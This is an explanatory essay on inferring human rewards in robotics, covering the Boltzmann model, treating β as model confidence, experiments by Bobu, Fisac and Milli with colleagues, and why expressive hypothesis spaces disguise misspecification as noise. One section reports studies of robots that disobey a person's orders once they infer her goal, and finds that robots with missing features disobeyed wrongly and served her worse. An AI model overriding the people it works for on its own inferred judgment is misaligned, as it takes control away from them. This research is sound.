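# When a wrong hypothesis space looks like noise: expressive models and the limits of detecting misspecification by confidence

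## How a machine infers what a person wants, and the two reasons it may fit badly

Reward inference is the task of working out a person's goal from their behavior. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. For example, the designer of a household robot does not know how each owner will want her belongings handled, but the owner can show the robot, or take hold of its arm and correct it. The method normally assumes that her goal is among those the robot can consider.

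Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a household example in which that assumption fails. A robot arm is carrying a cup, and a person who likes cups kept low pushes the arm towards the table. The robot's model includes the table only as an obstacle. It cannot represent a preference for keeping the cup close to the table, so no goal available to the robot explains her push well.

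When a person pushes a robot's arm to correct it, the push may fit badly with every goal in the robot's model for two reasons. She may have aimed for one of those goals and missed, because steering a jointed arm by hand is awkward. Or she may have pushed exactly as she intended, toward a goal the model doesn't include. More pushes will average out her errors in the first case, but in the second they can make the robot more confident in a wrong answer.

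### Features and linear rewards

To compare one motion with another, the robot needs numbers. A feature is a measured aspect of behaviour, and in their cup-carrying examples Bobu and colleagues use three: the squared speed of the arm added up along the path (low for an efficient motion), the distance to the table added up in the same way, and a penalty for coming within a set radius of a laptop. Write φ(x) for the list of feature values that a behaviour x produces, with signs turned so that more is better. An objective is then a list of weights θ, one weight per feature, and the reward is the weighted sum

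θ·φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + θ₃φ₃(x).

The hypothesis space, Θ, is the set of weightings the robot searches. If the designer leaves out the table feature, the robot can still trade efficiency against the laptop's safety in any proportion, but no weighting in Θ rewards closeness to the table for its own sake.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns how to behave. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since Rudolf Kalman's work of 1964, and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given way of behaving is optimal. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse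 Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) modelled the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features. This form is still in common use. For example, the simulated coffee-carrying robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has weights for its distance from a laptop, its height above the table, its distance from a person and how upright the cup stays.

A reward that is linear in its features can still be flexible, because a feature can be almost anything, including the output of a neural network. Bobu and colleagues describe the features as a subset of an infinite set that together could represent any reward. The designer can include only some of them, so Θ is missing anything the person cares about that the included features don't capture.

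### The Boltzmann model

Weights rank behaviours, but they do not by themselves predict what a person will do. The simplest link would be to assume that people always choose the best behaviour available. That would be disastrous for inference, since a single clumsy demonstration would have probability zero under the true objective and would rule it out for good. Most work in the field uses a softer link, the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses a behaviour with probability proportional to exp(β × reward):

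P(x | θ, β) = exp(β θ·φ(x)) / Σ_y exp(β θ·φ(y)).

The denominator sums over everything she could have done (for continuous motions, the sum becomes an integral). A push therefore counts in favour of an objective only to the extent that it serves that objective better than the other available pushes would have.

The coefficient β sets how strongly reward affects choice. If the rewards of two routes differ by 1, then at β = 0 the difference has no effect and each route has probability one half. At β = 1 the better route has a probability of about 73 per cent, and at β = 5 about 99 per cent. As β grows without limit, the model approaches the perfect optimiser. Depending on the paper, β is called the rationality coefficient, inverse temperature or situational confidence. Most systems set it to a constant before learning starts.

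*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this curve by assuming that a person settles for a result within some tolerated error of the best. Many probability distributions over her choices satisfy that condition. The Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumptions, in the sense that it has the greatest entropy, and its β rises as the tolerated error shrinks. The derivation makes the model a reasonable default, but it does not show that people really behave this way, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer models of human rationality.

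Developers also use this formula outside robotics. When they train a language model on people's choices between two of its outputs, they usually assume Boltzmann choice with two options. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), they usually treat β as one fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall.

### Why θ needs a fixed length

The formula leaves the value of β ambiguous, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret it, because θ and β appear only as a product. Suppose θ = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 5. Multiplying the weights by ten and dividing β by ten gives θ = (6, 8) and β = 0.5. The product is (3, 4) in both cases, so every behaviour keeps the same probability. In general, (θ, β) and (cθ, β/c) are the same model for any positive c, and no amount of data can favour one over the other.

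Comparing β across objectives is therefore meaningless unless the scale of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues fix it by allowing only weight vectors of length 1, so that the direction of θ represents the trade-off between features and β alone represents how closely behaviour follows that trade-off. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that they know the expert's β and put an upper bound on the length of θ. With β held constant, a shorter θ describes a person who chooses more randomly. Learning from choices between outputs has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that β is assumed to be 1 in the common model, and notes that nobody can estimate it without a reference reward to calibrate against.

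Even with the length fixed, β depends on the units in which the features are measured. If every feature is a distance and the designer switches from metres to centimetres, the fitted β falls a hundredfold, even though the person's behaviour hasn't changed. Values of β are comparable between candidates that use the same features in the same units.

### Why uncertainty over θ gives no warning

A robot that committed itself to a single best guess after one push would plainly be overconfident. Bayesian methods avoid this by keeping a probability for every candidate. The robot starts with a prior P(θ), observes a behaviour x, and updates:

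P(θ | x) = P(x | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(x | θ′) P(θ′).

Here P(x | θ) is the Boltzmann probability with β held constant. The update raises the probability of candidates that made the observed behaviour likely and lowers the probability of those that made it unlikely. The resulting posterior becomes the prior for the next input. Bajgar and colleagues credit Ramachandran and Amir with the first such method, in 2007, and argue for keeping the whole distribution because a point estimate hides how much uncertainty remains after a limited set of demonstrations.

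The robot tracks its uncertainty about which candidate is right, but it does not detect when all of them are bad. Dividing by the sum over all candidates makes the posterior add up to one, which cancels the overall level of fit and leaves only the ratios between candidates. The following invented example has three candidates with equal priors and two pushes, one that the candidates explain tolerably and one that they explain a thousand times worse.

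| Candidate objective | Probability of push A | Posterior after A | Probability of push B | Posterior after B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move efficiently | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| Keep away from the laptop | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Both equally | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

The two posteriors are identical, and repetition makes the problem worse. After ten pushes like B, each independent of the others given the objective, the ratio between the probability of "move efficiently" and that of either rival has grown from 2 to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The robot now assigns "move efficiently" a probability of 99.8 per cent, although it explains each push as badly as it did at the start.

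A spread-out posterior is no more reliable as a sign that the hypothesis space is wrong. It can mean that no candidate is right, but it also occurs when the input has no bearing on the difference between the candidates. Bobu and colleagues distinguish the question of which hypothesis is correct from the question of whether any of them is. The posterior can help answer only the first, because it is calculated on the assumption that one of the hypotheses is correct.

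*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group, opens with an example of the possible consequences. A woman pushes the robot's arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for distance from the table, which her push also changes. It therefore learns to carry things closer to the table, which she never asked for.

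The denominator contains the information about overall fit, and it is a thousand times smaller for push B than for push A. But its raw size is hard to interpret, because a person can push an arm in so many ways that any particular push has a tiny probability even under the true objective. A useful measure of fit needs a scale that runs from random to optimal, which makes β a candidate.

### Noise, misspecification and two related terms

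Suppose someone wants to work out how a colleague chooses where to eat lunch, and considers only price and distance. The colleague goes every day to the same café, which is both the cheapest and the nearest. She may be saving money or saving time, and her choices fit both explanations equally well. This is called underdetermination, which means that several hypotheses fit the data equally well, whether or not the true one is among them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it arises because people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. No amount of data from one environment can remove all of it. Villin and colleagues point to rewards that differ only in situations the person can never reach, so nothing she does could reveal the difference. Underdetermination does not cause poor fit by itself,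 because it means that too many hypotheses fit well.

If the guesser also considers the cuisine, the length of the queue, the music and who else is going, the list will contain good explanations for more patterns of lunches. The expressiveness of a hypothesis space is the number of different patterns of behaviour it can explain well. A more expressive space is more likely to contain the truth, but it also has more ways to fit a pattern by accident.

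A poor fit can have two separate causes. One is noise, which is variation that follows no objective and would differ if the same situation were repeated. On some days, for example, the colleague chooses between two cafés that are equally good in every respect she cares about. If she faced the same choice on the same day again, she might well pick the other one.

Or she has a peanut allergy and walks past cheap places nearby because they cook with peanuts. No weighting of price and distance matches what she wants. This is misspecification, meaning that the true objective is not in the hypothesis space. Skalse and Abate mostly use the word for a related error, a wrong assumption about how people's wants relate to their actions. They think some error of that kind is unavoidable, since a complete account of the relationship would amount to solving much of psychology. A machine could make that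 error even if its hypotheses included peanuts, and it could leave peanuts out while getting the relationship exactly right.

Unlike noise, her allergy affects her choices consistently. She would pass the same cafés tomorrow for the same reason. But the Boltzmann model has no separate term for the allergy. If cafés are scored only by price and distance, avoiding peanuts and absentmindedly walking into the wrong café both count as failures to pick the best one. If the guesser fits β to her lunches, either can lower the estimate.

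## The case for treating poor fit as a warning

Noise and misspecification can both lower β. In most everyday tasks, misspecification is the better explanation for a very low value, because people are reasonably good at getting what they want. A woman carrying a cup across her own kitchen may wobble, but she will rarely take a path that serves her purpose no better than one picked at random. If her behaviour looks random under every objective in the robot's model, she is probably pursuing one that the model lacks.

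An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that in 100 of every 1,000 interactions the person wants something outside the hypothesis space, and that her behaviour fits badly in 80 of them. In the other 900 the space contains her objective, but the fit is still bad 45 times (5 per cent) because she was unusually clumsy. Of the 125 bad fits, 80 come from misspecification, so seeing a bad fit raises the probability of misspecification from 10 per cent to 64 per cent.

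The argument depends on the 5 per cent figure being low and the 80 per cent figure being high. The first will be low if people are competent at the task. It is less obvious that a wrong hypothesis space usually makes purposeful behaviour look bad, which would make the second high.

Even a 64 per cent chance can be worth acting on, because a false alarm may lead only to a question or one ignored push, while a misunderstood push can change how the robot behaves from then on. The warning also doesn't require the designer to guess what is missing. Bobu and colleagues consider starting with a richer model or enlarging it as data arrive, but argue that even a complex model will leave something out. They add that refitting it to a person's latest few inputs risks overfitting, or adjusting the model to accidents in the data.

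### Orders that no objective can justify

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents an early version of the idea. It studies a robot that may refuse orders. At each step, a person orders an action. The robot treats the order as evidence about θ, then takes the action that scores best under its updated estimate. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, this robot can eventually serve her better than one that always obeys, because it learns from many orders and can disregard a bad one.

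That advantage depends on the robot having the right features. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed more often than they should have, and some earned the person less reward than blind obedience would have. Extra, irrelevant features did less harm. They made robots more obedient than the correct model would have, but the robots still learned to outperform blind obedience.

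To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues used a property of the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the observed orders most probable. After a single order, this estimate makes that order the best available action if any θ can. A robot that uses this estimate should therefore agree with almost every order when it considers each one alone.

The paper illustrates an exception with three actions whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the person orders the middle action. If the two weights add up to a positive number, the third action is best. If the sum is negative, the first is best, and if it is zero, all three tie. No weighting makes the middle action the single best choice, so her order is "dominated". She may have made a mistake, but if she keeps giving dominated orders, she is probably responding to something the robot doesn't measure. For example,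 the middle action might be the only one that keeps the cup upright.

The test starts with a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence, and records whether that matches the action it was ordered to take. If the share of matches falls noticeably below one, the robot goes on obeying after the trial. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate of θ. Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten available actions and a trial of ten orders. When features were missing, the robot earned more with the test than without it. When none were missing, it did equally well either way.

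This test gives a yes or no for each order, so an order that is almost the best counts the same as a terrible one. It also relies on the maximum likelihood estimate. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple property could play the same role for a robot that averages over the whole posterior, which is optimal when the model is right. A graded measure would avoid both problems, and the Boltzmann model already includes one, β.

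### Reading β as the reliability of the model

β is usually called the rationality coefficient, which suggests a trait of the person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes interpreting it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behavior. In the paper, a small quadcopter has to cross a room without hitting a person walking there. Its model assumes that she is heading straight for a known destination. If she steps around a coffee spill missing from the model, she is behaving sensibly, but her path looks irrational under the model. Fisac and colleagues therefore call β "model confidence".

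The quadcopter keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. A step towards the destination makes high values more probable, and a step in an unexpected direction makes low values more probable. Between observations the program spreads the probabilities out slightly, so older steps count for less and confidence can recover.

These probabilities shape the forecast of where she will go. When β is high, the forecast is a narrow band leading to her destination, so the quadcopter can pass close by. A low β spreads the forecast out in every direction, and the quadcopter has to leave more room. The planner rejects any position where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent.

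Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a version that estimated β with two that fixed it, one at 0.05 and one at 10. When people walked straight to a known destination, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill that was missing from the model, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed farther away than either fixed version and arrived sooner. In a third layout, people visited two known destinations and then returned to their starting point, which the model did not include as a destination. All three kept similar distances, but the version that estimated β was several seconds faster.

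The recorded walkers could not react to a simulated aircraft, so these trials tested prediction without interaction. They covered two modeling errors, a missing obstacle and a missing destination, and estimating β helped with both. Work on the approach continues, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for this kind of inference.

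The quadcopter has its own goal and only has to avoid the person. A household robot arm that learns from a person's pushes gets its goal from that person, so misreading a push can change what the arm tries to do. In 2018 Bobu and colleagues adapted the confidence estimate to this problem for physical corrections, and in 2020 extended it to full demonstrations.

### Estimating the objective and the confidence together

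The ordinary Bayesian update from the previous section holds β constant and asks which θ is most probable. The 2020 method assigns a probability b(θ, β) to every pair of an objective and a confidence level. After observing a behaviour x, the robot computes

b′(θ, β) = P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ_θ′,β′ P(x | θ′, β′) b(θ′, β′).

An invented example shows what the extra dimension adds. A person can move a cup along any of four routes. One is short, one stays well clear of the laptop, and the other two have neither advantage. The robot's model has two candidate objectives, "move efficiently" and "keep away from the laptop". Each objective gives a reward of 1 to the route that best meets it and 0 to the other three. The robot considers β values of 0, 1 and 3 and starts with all six pairs of objective and β equally probable.

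If the person wants efficiency, she takes the short route with probability 25 per cent at β = 0, 48 per cent at β = 1 and 87 per cent at β = 3. If she wants to avoid the laptop, the figures are 25, 17 and 4 per cent. Both candidates give the two remaining routes those same low figures. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling produces these posteriors:

| Observed choice | Candidate objective | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
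| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short route | Move efficiently | 12.1% | 23.0% | 42.2% |
| Short route | Keep away from the laptop | 12.1% | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| A route with neither advantage | Move efficiently | 26.7% | 18.7% | 4.6% |
| A route with neither advantage | Keep away from the laptop | 26.7% | 18.7% | 4.6% |

After the short route, efficiency has most of the probability, and its most probable β is 3. After a route with neither advantage, the most probable β is 0 for both candidates. With β fixed, the second update would have shown only that the candidates were tied.

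Bobu and colleagues turn this pattern into a rule. For each θ, the robot finds the most probable β. If that value is below a threshold ε for every θ, the robot raises a flag:

for every θ in Θ, argmax_β b′(β | θ) < ε.

With ε = 0.5, the useless route in the example raises a flag, but the short route doesn't. A single well-fitting candidate prevents the flag because it gives the robot at least one plausible explanation for what the person did.

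For a given θ, the β that best fits a single behaviour makes the model's expected reward equal to the reward that behaviour earned. At β = 0, the expected reward is the average over all the alternatives. The best-fitting β is therefore 0 whenever the behaviour scores at or below that average, and it rises as the behaviour approaches the best one available. A flag means that the person's behaviour scored little or no better than average under every θ in the hypothesis space.

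Low confidence also limits what the robot learns. At β = 0 the Boltzmann formula gives each of N possible behaviours the probability 1/N, whatever θ is. Substituting this into Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | x, β = 0) = (1/N) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ (1/N) P(θ′) = P(θ).

When β = 0, the posterior equals the prior, so the robot ignores the input. Values slightly above 0 have nearly the same effect. If a push scores one point higher under one candidate than under another, and the denominators are about equal, then at β = 0.01 the push multiplies the odds of the first candidate over the second by only 1.01. Ten such pushes multiply the odds by about 1.1, whereas ten pushes made the robot almost certain in the earlier example with fixed β.

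Repetition can strengthen the warning. If the person in the four-route example takes the same useless route ten times in a row, the probability of β = 0 rises to 97 per cent. Although her choices are perfectly consistent, the model's best description of them is random choice. This is why Fisac and colleagues treat β as a fact about the model.

How the robot should respond to a low β depends on the task. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that it stop and ask for clarification when a misunderstanding could be serious. When the robot is doing a familiar job and accommodating preferences where it can, it could dismiss the input. It could also avoid a threshold by summing the posterior over β and planning with the resulting probabilities for θ, so that it learns less from inputs it explains less well. Bobu's experiments focused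 on this last option.

### How the method handles a push

Updating every pair of θ and β takes too long when a person is holding the arm and expects it to respond. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β without searching over objectives. They assume that the person first decides how she wants the features to change, then chooses a push to produce that change.

Write u for her push, a list of the turning forces she applies at the arm's joints, and ‖u‖² for her effort, the sum of their squares. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and calculates the features of the new path. It then searches for u*, the push that would have produced the same features with the least effort. Every push that produces those features earns the same reward θ·φ, whatever θ is, so that term cancels out of the Boltzmann formula and only the effort remains. After a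 standard approximation of the denominator, the probability of the observed push is proportional to

β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight that the person places on effort. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives the value that makes the push most probable:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The bracket in the denominator is her wasted effort. Suppose the robot's model includes only height above the table, that k = 7 and λ = 1, and that lowering the cup by the observed amount needs a straight downward push of strength 1. If she achieves it with a push 10 degrees off the vertical, she wastes about 0.03 units of effort, and β̂ is about 113. If her push is 60 degrees off, it must be twice as strong to have the same downward effect. She then wastes 3 units, and β̂ falls to about 1.2. (The geometry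 is simplified, since a real arm turns forces at its joints into motion in a more complicated way.)

The same reasoning applies when a person turns the gripper to straighten a tilted cup and happens to lower the cup a little. This is a very inefficient way to lower a cup, so β̂ is low. That suggests she was trying to do something else, and the robot can infer this without a feature for the cup's angle.

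To use β̂, the robot needs a way to tell which values are low. Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew whether a given set of features could explain each push. They fitted one curve to the β̂ values of explainable pushes and another to those of unexplainable ones. For each new push, the robot compares the heights of the two curves at that push's β̂ and, starting from even odds, computes the probability that the push was explainable. People often disturb several features by accident, so the robot does this calculation separately for each feature.

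The robot then changes its weights by

θ_new = θ_old + α w (φ(x_D) − φ(x_R)).

Here x_R is the path the robot had planned, x_D is the path as bent by the push, and α is a step size. The factor w is the probability that the push was explainable, after also accounting for the size of the feature change. At w = 1 this is the standard update, which treats every push as explainable, and at w = 0 the weights don't change. Calculating w requires a model of how features change when a push is unexplainable. Bobu and colleagues assume random scatter around the planned path, and the designer must choose its width. If the scatter is far too wide or far too narrow, w goes to 1 for every push and the robot never detects an unexplainable one.

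### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues tested the joint posterior on demonstrations by asking 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand. After practising, the participants moved the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from the upper shelf of a cupboard to just above a table, passing over a laptop.

The robot's model had the efficiency, table and laptop features described earlier. Each feature's weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1. After scaling every combination of weights to length 1 and removing duplicates, the researchers had 19 weight vectors. They paired each vector with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, each roughly three times the one before, giving 171 pairs.

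The Boltzmann denominator should cover every path the arm could take, which is far too many to calculate. The researchers used 1,500 sampled paths instead. They drew random weightings of the three features and had a planning program find a good path for each. They say this sampling scheme has no theoretical justification, though it worked in practice. The scheme also affects what β means. A value near 0 means that a demonstration scored no better than the average of these paths, each of which the program had planned for some weighting of the three features.

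Before testing demonstrations from people, they tried some generated by the planning program. A path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible produced the correct weights and the highest available β. A path designed to keep the cup away from the person's body, a distance none of the three features measured, produced a posterior spread over all 19 weight vectors at the lowest values of β. Because a program generated this path, its low β can't have come from clumsiness, which makes it the clearest evidence in the paper that a missing feature can look like random behaviour.

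The human demonstrations gave similar results. When the researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the objective that put all its weight on the laptop. The other two passed too close to it. The hypothesis space was correctly specified, and the robot still identified the right objective from all 12 demonstrations combined. But the two careless demonstrations were enough to lower the most probable β to about 1, compared with 100 for one of the best demonstrations alone.

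The participants also demonstrated how to keep the cup away from their bodies. None of the 19 weight vectors explained these demonstrations well, and confidence was low for all of them. Combining the 12 demonstrations moved more of the probability to the lowest β. Noise and misspecification both lowered the estimate of β, but in these two sets of demonstrations misspecification lowered it much more.

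A threshold between the two results would have separated them. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing one by running a few simulated demonstrations, since the absolute value of β has no fixed meaning. However, they judged the results by inspecting the posteriors and did not report how often a threshold would have given false alarms or missed real cases. The pattern was also less clear in two other sets, one in which avoiding the body often meant avoiding the laptop too, and one in which people had trouble demonstrating closeness to the table.

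### Testing the estimate on pushes

To study corrections, the researchers recruited 12 more people and had the arm follow a fixed path without learning. They asked each participant to push it once per run to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. Afterwards they calculated what β̂ would have been for robots with different sets of features.

This design allowed the same push to count as explainable for one robot and unexplainable for another. Each participant's skill was the same in both calculations, so differences in skill could not easily account for the result. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher for explainable pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). If the two kinds of push had the same average β̂, a difference at least this large would occur about 17 times in 10,000.

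The p-value shows that the averages differ, but not how reliably the robot could classify a single push. By the usual conversion from the F value, explainability accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in β̂ that the other terms in the analysis left unexplained. That may understate how useful β̂ is, because its values were spread very unevenly. Those for unexplainable pushes clustered near 0, while those for explainable pushes were higher on average and varied much more, since some people pushed more skilfully than others. A high β̂ is therefore good evidence that the robot's features can explain a push, but a low one is weaker evidence that they can't, which is a reason to scale the update by a probability rather than apply a strict cutoff.

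The recordings also showed the harm in ignoring the problem. Pushes aimed at a feature the robot lacked still changed the features it did have by amounts large enough to matter, so a robot that learned from every push would have adjusted its weights each time.

The researchers then ran a live user study with 12 participants, 10 of whom had technical backgrounds and none of whom had used the arm before. They compared the standard update with the one scaled by confidence, on corrections that the robot's features could or could not explain. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The participants did not know how the methods worked, and each used both in random order. To give everyone the same goal, the researchers first showed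 them the path to teach.

The main measure was regret, the difference between the feature values of the desired path and those of the path the robot took. Regret was significantly lower with the scaled update when the corrections were unexplainable (p = 0.001), but the two methods did not differ detectably when the corrections were explainable (p = 0.9991). The robot's weights also moved around less with the scaled update when the corrections were unexplainable (p = 0.0025), which suggests that the robot was undoing fewer of its own mistakes.

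The participants noticed some of this, rating the scaled update significantly better at avoiding changes they had not asked for. The paper reports p = 0.0046, although the F value and degrees of freedom printed beside it would give about 0.02. Participants' ratings of whether the robot had completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods. That fits the method's limits, because a robot that recognises a push as unexplainable avoids learning the wrong preference from it but still cannot represent the preference behind it.

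The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same results for corrections, so these count as one set of experiments. They show that estimating confidence can limit the damage from a missing feature on a real arm with ordinary users, and that it does no measurable harm when the features are adequate. But the researchers had calibrated the robot's curves on earlier pushes aimed at the table distance and the angle of the cup, the same two things that participants corrected in the user study. This helped the robot in a way that might not be possible elsewhere. In a home, the designer would have to calibrate the robot without knowing what the owner's unexplainable pushes would be meant to correct.

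### How small the hypothesis spaces were

The hypothesis spaces in these experiments were all small. The pedestrian model had at most a short list of destinations, and the demonstrations used 19 mixtures of three features. Milli and colleagues worked with larger sets of features, but in simulations where the numbers were random.

Poor fit is a more reliable warning when the hypothesis space is small. A demonstration of how to avoid someone's body would go undetected only if it looked purposeful under one of 19 trade-offs between efficiency, the table and the laptop. Most such demonstrations won't, unless the table or laptop happens to be in the right place. This keeps the 80 per cent figure high in the invented calculation at the start of this section. Bobu and colleagues say that their experiments cover only simple motion planning with a few features, and that perhaps their biggest limitation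 is that a more expressive space might contain a wrong objective that explains the input anyway.

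## Why an expressive hypothesis space can explain almost any input

When a person wants something outside the robot's hypothesis space, one of the robot's candidates may still explain her input fairly well. The robot then adopts that candidate and attributes the small remaining mismatch to imprecision in her input, which Bobu and colleagues (2020) describe as "confusing misspecification for slight noise". They call this problem fundamental and expect it to happen more often in expressive hypothesis spaces, where some candidate may fit whatever she does.

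More work could remove most of the paper's other limitations, such as the simple tasks and the short list of features, but not this one, which follows from how the warning works. The robot gives the warning only when every candidate hypothesis fits badly. Adding features is the obvious way to make misspecification rarer, but each new feature also gives wrong hypotheses another way to fit, which makes any remaining misspecification harder to notice.

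### Adding candidates can only improve the best fit

Enlarging the hypothesis space can remove a flag but never create one. The rule raises a flag only if β is low for every θ in Θ, so each added candidate is one more condition to meet. A candidate that fits well enough to prevent a flag in the small space also prevents it in the larger one, and adding a single well-fitting candidate removes a flag that the small space raised.

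The same holds for the fit itself. Write F(θ) for the highest probability that θ gives to the observed behaviour at any value of β. If Θ′ contains everything in Θ and possibly more, then

max F(θ) over Θ′ ≥ max F(θ) over Θ,

because the best member of Θ is also available in Θ′. Adding a feature is one way of enlarging the space. The old weighting (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has the same length and makes the same predictions, and new weightings join it.

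The argument assumes that the designer changes nothing else, including the list of behaviours the person could have chosen. Bobu and colleagues generated that list from the robot's features. If they had added a feature and generated a new list, it might have included better alternatives, which could have lowered an old candidate's β. With a fixed list, the inequality holds even if none of the new candidates is what the person wants.

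It doesn't show how much the fit improves. A new feature with the same value on every path would not change the fit. The improvement from a useful feature depends on where the person's choice lies among her options.

### Which choices a linear reward can justify

With two features, each path can be plotted as a point on a plane. A weighting θ is a direction on the plane, and the best path is the point farthest in that direction. The convex hull of the points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. A path can be the single best choice under some weighting exactly when its point is a corner of the convex hull.

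To see why only corners qualify, take a point x that is not a corner. Its features are then a weighted average of the features of other options, φ(x) = Σ λᵢφ(yᵢ), where the λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. Its reward is the same average of their rewards:

θ·φ(x) = Σ λᵢ θ·φ(yᵢ) ≤ the largest θ·φ(yᵢ).

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some alternative always does at least as well as x. But if x is a corner, a straight line can separate it from all the other points, and the direction perpendicular to that line gives a weighting that makes x the best. With more than two features, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

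The dominated order in the paper by Milli and colleagues is an example. The three actions had features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the middle one lay on the line between the other two. Suppose the designer adds a third feature, how upright the cup stays, on which the middle action scores 1 and the others 0. The three points now form a triangle with the middle action at a corner, so the robot can explain the order. Here the added feature was the right one. But if weights can be negative, almost any other measurement, such as the arm's distance from a window, would also have let the robot explain the order, as long as the middle action's value differed from the average of the other two. If weights can't be negative, the middle action's value must be higher than both that average and the third action's value.

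With enough features, every option becomes a corner. Three points that don't line up make a triangle, and four points that don't lie in one plane make a solid with four corners. Likewise, n options described by n − 1 features are all corners if the points are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignment. If the weights can be negative, they can then give the options any scores, up to a constant, because there are n − 1 weights to match n − 1 differences between scores. The robot can therefore explain any choice in that situation perfectly. It can even reproduce how often the person makes each choice, so β measures only how predictable she is.

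A robot arm can follow infinitely many paths, so no designer will supply one feature fewer than the number of options, but far fewer can be enough to explain any choice. Suppose that keeping the cup t centimetres farther from a laptop takes t² units of effort, so each extra centimetre takes more effort than the last. If a person's weight on clearance is 14 and her weight on effort is 1, she does best at 7 centimetres, where 14t − t² is largest. If her weight on clearance is 24, she does best at 12. With just these two features, every distance is optimal for some weight on clearance. A woman who leaves 12 centimetres because she is steering around her own elbow will therefore look like a perfect optimiser with a clearance weight of 24.

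### Four paths, one wrong explanation

The following invented example illustrates the problem numerically. A person can carry a cup along any of four paths. She wants to keep the cup away from her body, but the robot doesn't measure the distance between them.

| Path | Efficiency | Distance from laptop | Keeps clear of her body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | No |
| B | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0 | No |
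| D | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Suppose the robot's model includes only efficiency, and she picks B. The best-fitting β makes the model's expected efficiency equal to 2, the efficiency of B. Writing z for exp(β), this simplifies to z³ − z − 2 = 0, so z ≈ 1.52 and β̂ ≈ 0.42. At that value, the model gives B a probability of 0.28, barely above the 0.25 that random choice would give. With the threshold of 0.5 from the earlier example, the robot correctly raises a flag.

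Now the designer adds distance from the laptop as a feature. A candidate reward function that depends only on this distance gives B a reward of 2, D a reward of 1 and the others 0. B is the best path, so raising β always improves the fit. The probability of B is 61 per cent at β = 1, 95 per cent at β = 3, and approaches 100 per cent as β grows. The flag disappears, although the person's behaviour has not changed and the new feature is unrelated to her reason for choosing B.

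Next she demonstrates D, which also protects her body. If the weights can't be negative, adding efficiency to the objective doesn't improve the fit, because the average efficiency of her two choices is below the average for all four paths. The best fit is still the laptop objective on its own. The average laptop distance of her two choices is 1.5, and the model's expected distance equals 1.5 when exp(β) = 3, so β̂ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At that value, the model gives B a probability of 64 per cent, D 21 per cent, and A and C 7 per cent each. This estimate doesn't trigger the flag. The robot concludes that she wants to protect the laptop and is sometimes careless about it, although she intended both choices.

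After B alone, the robot holds a wrong objective with high confidence, and there is no mismatch to examine. Adding D leaves the objective unchanged but lowers the confidence to moderate and creates a mismatch, which the robot interprets as slight noise. The warning by Bobu and colleagues about slight noise describes this second state. The first is harder to detect, because even a designer who inspected the estimate of β would see no sign of a problem.

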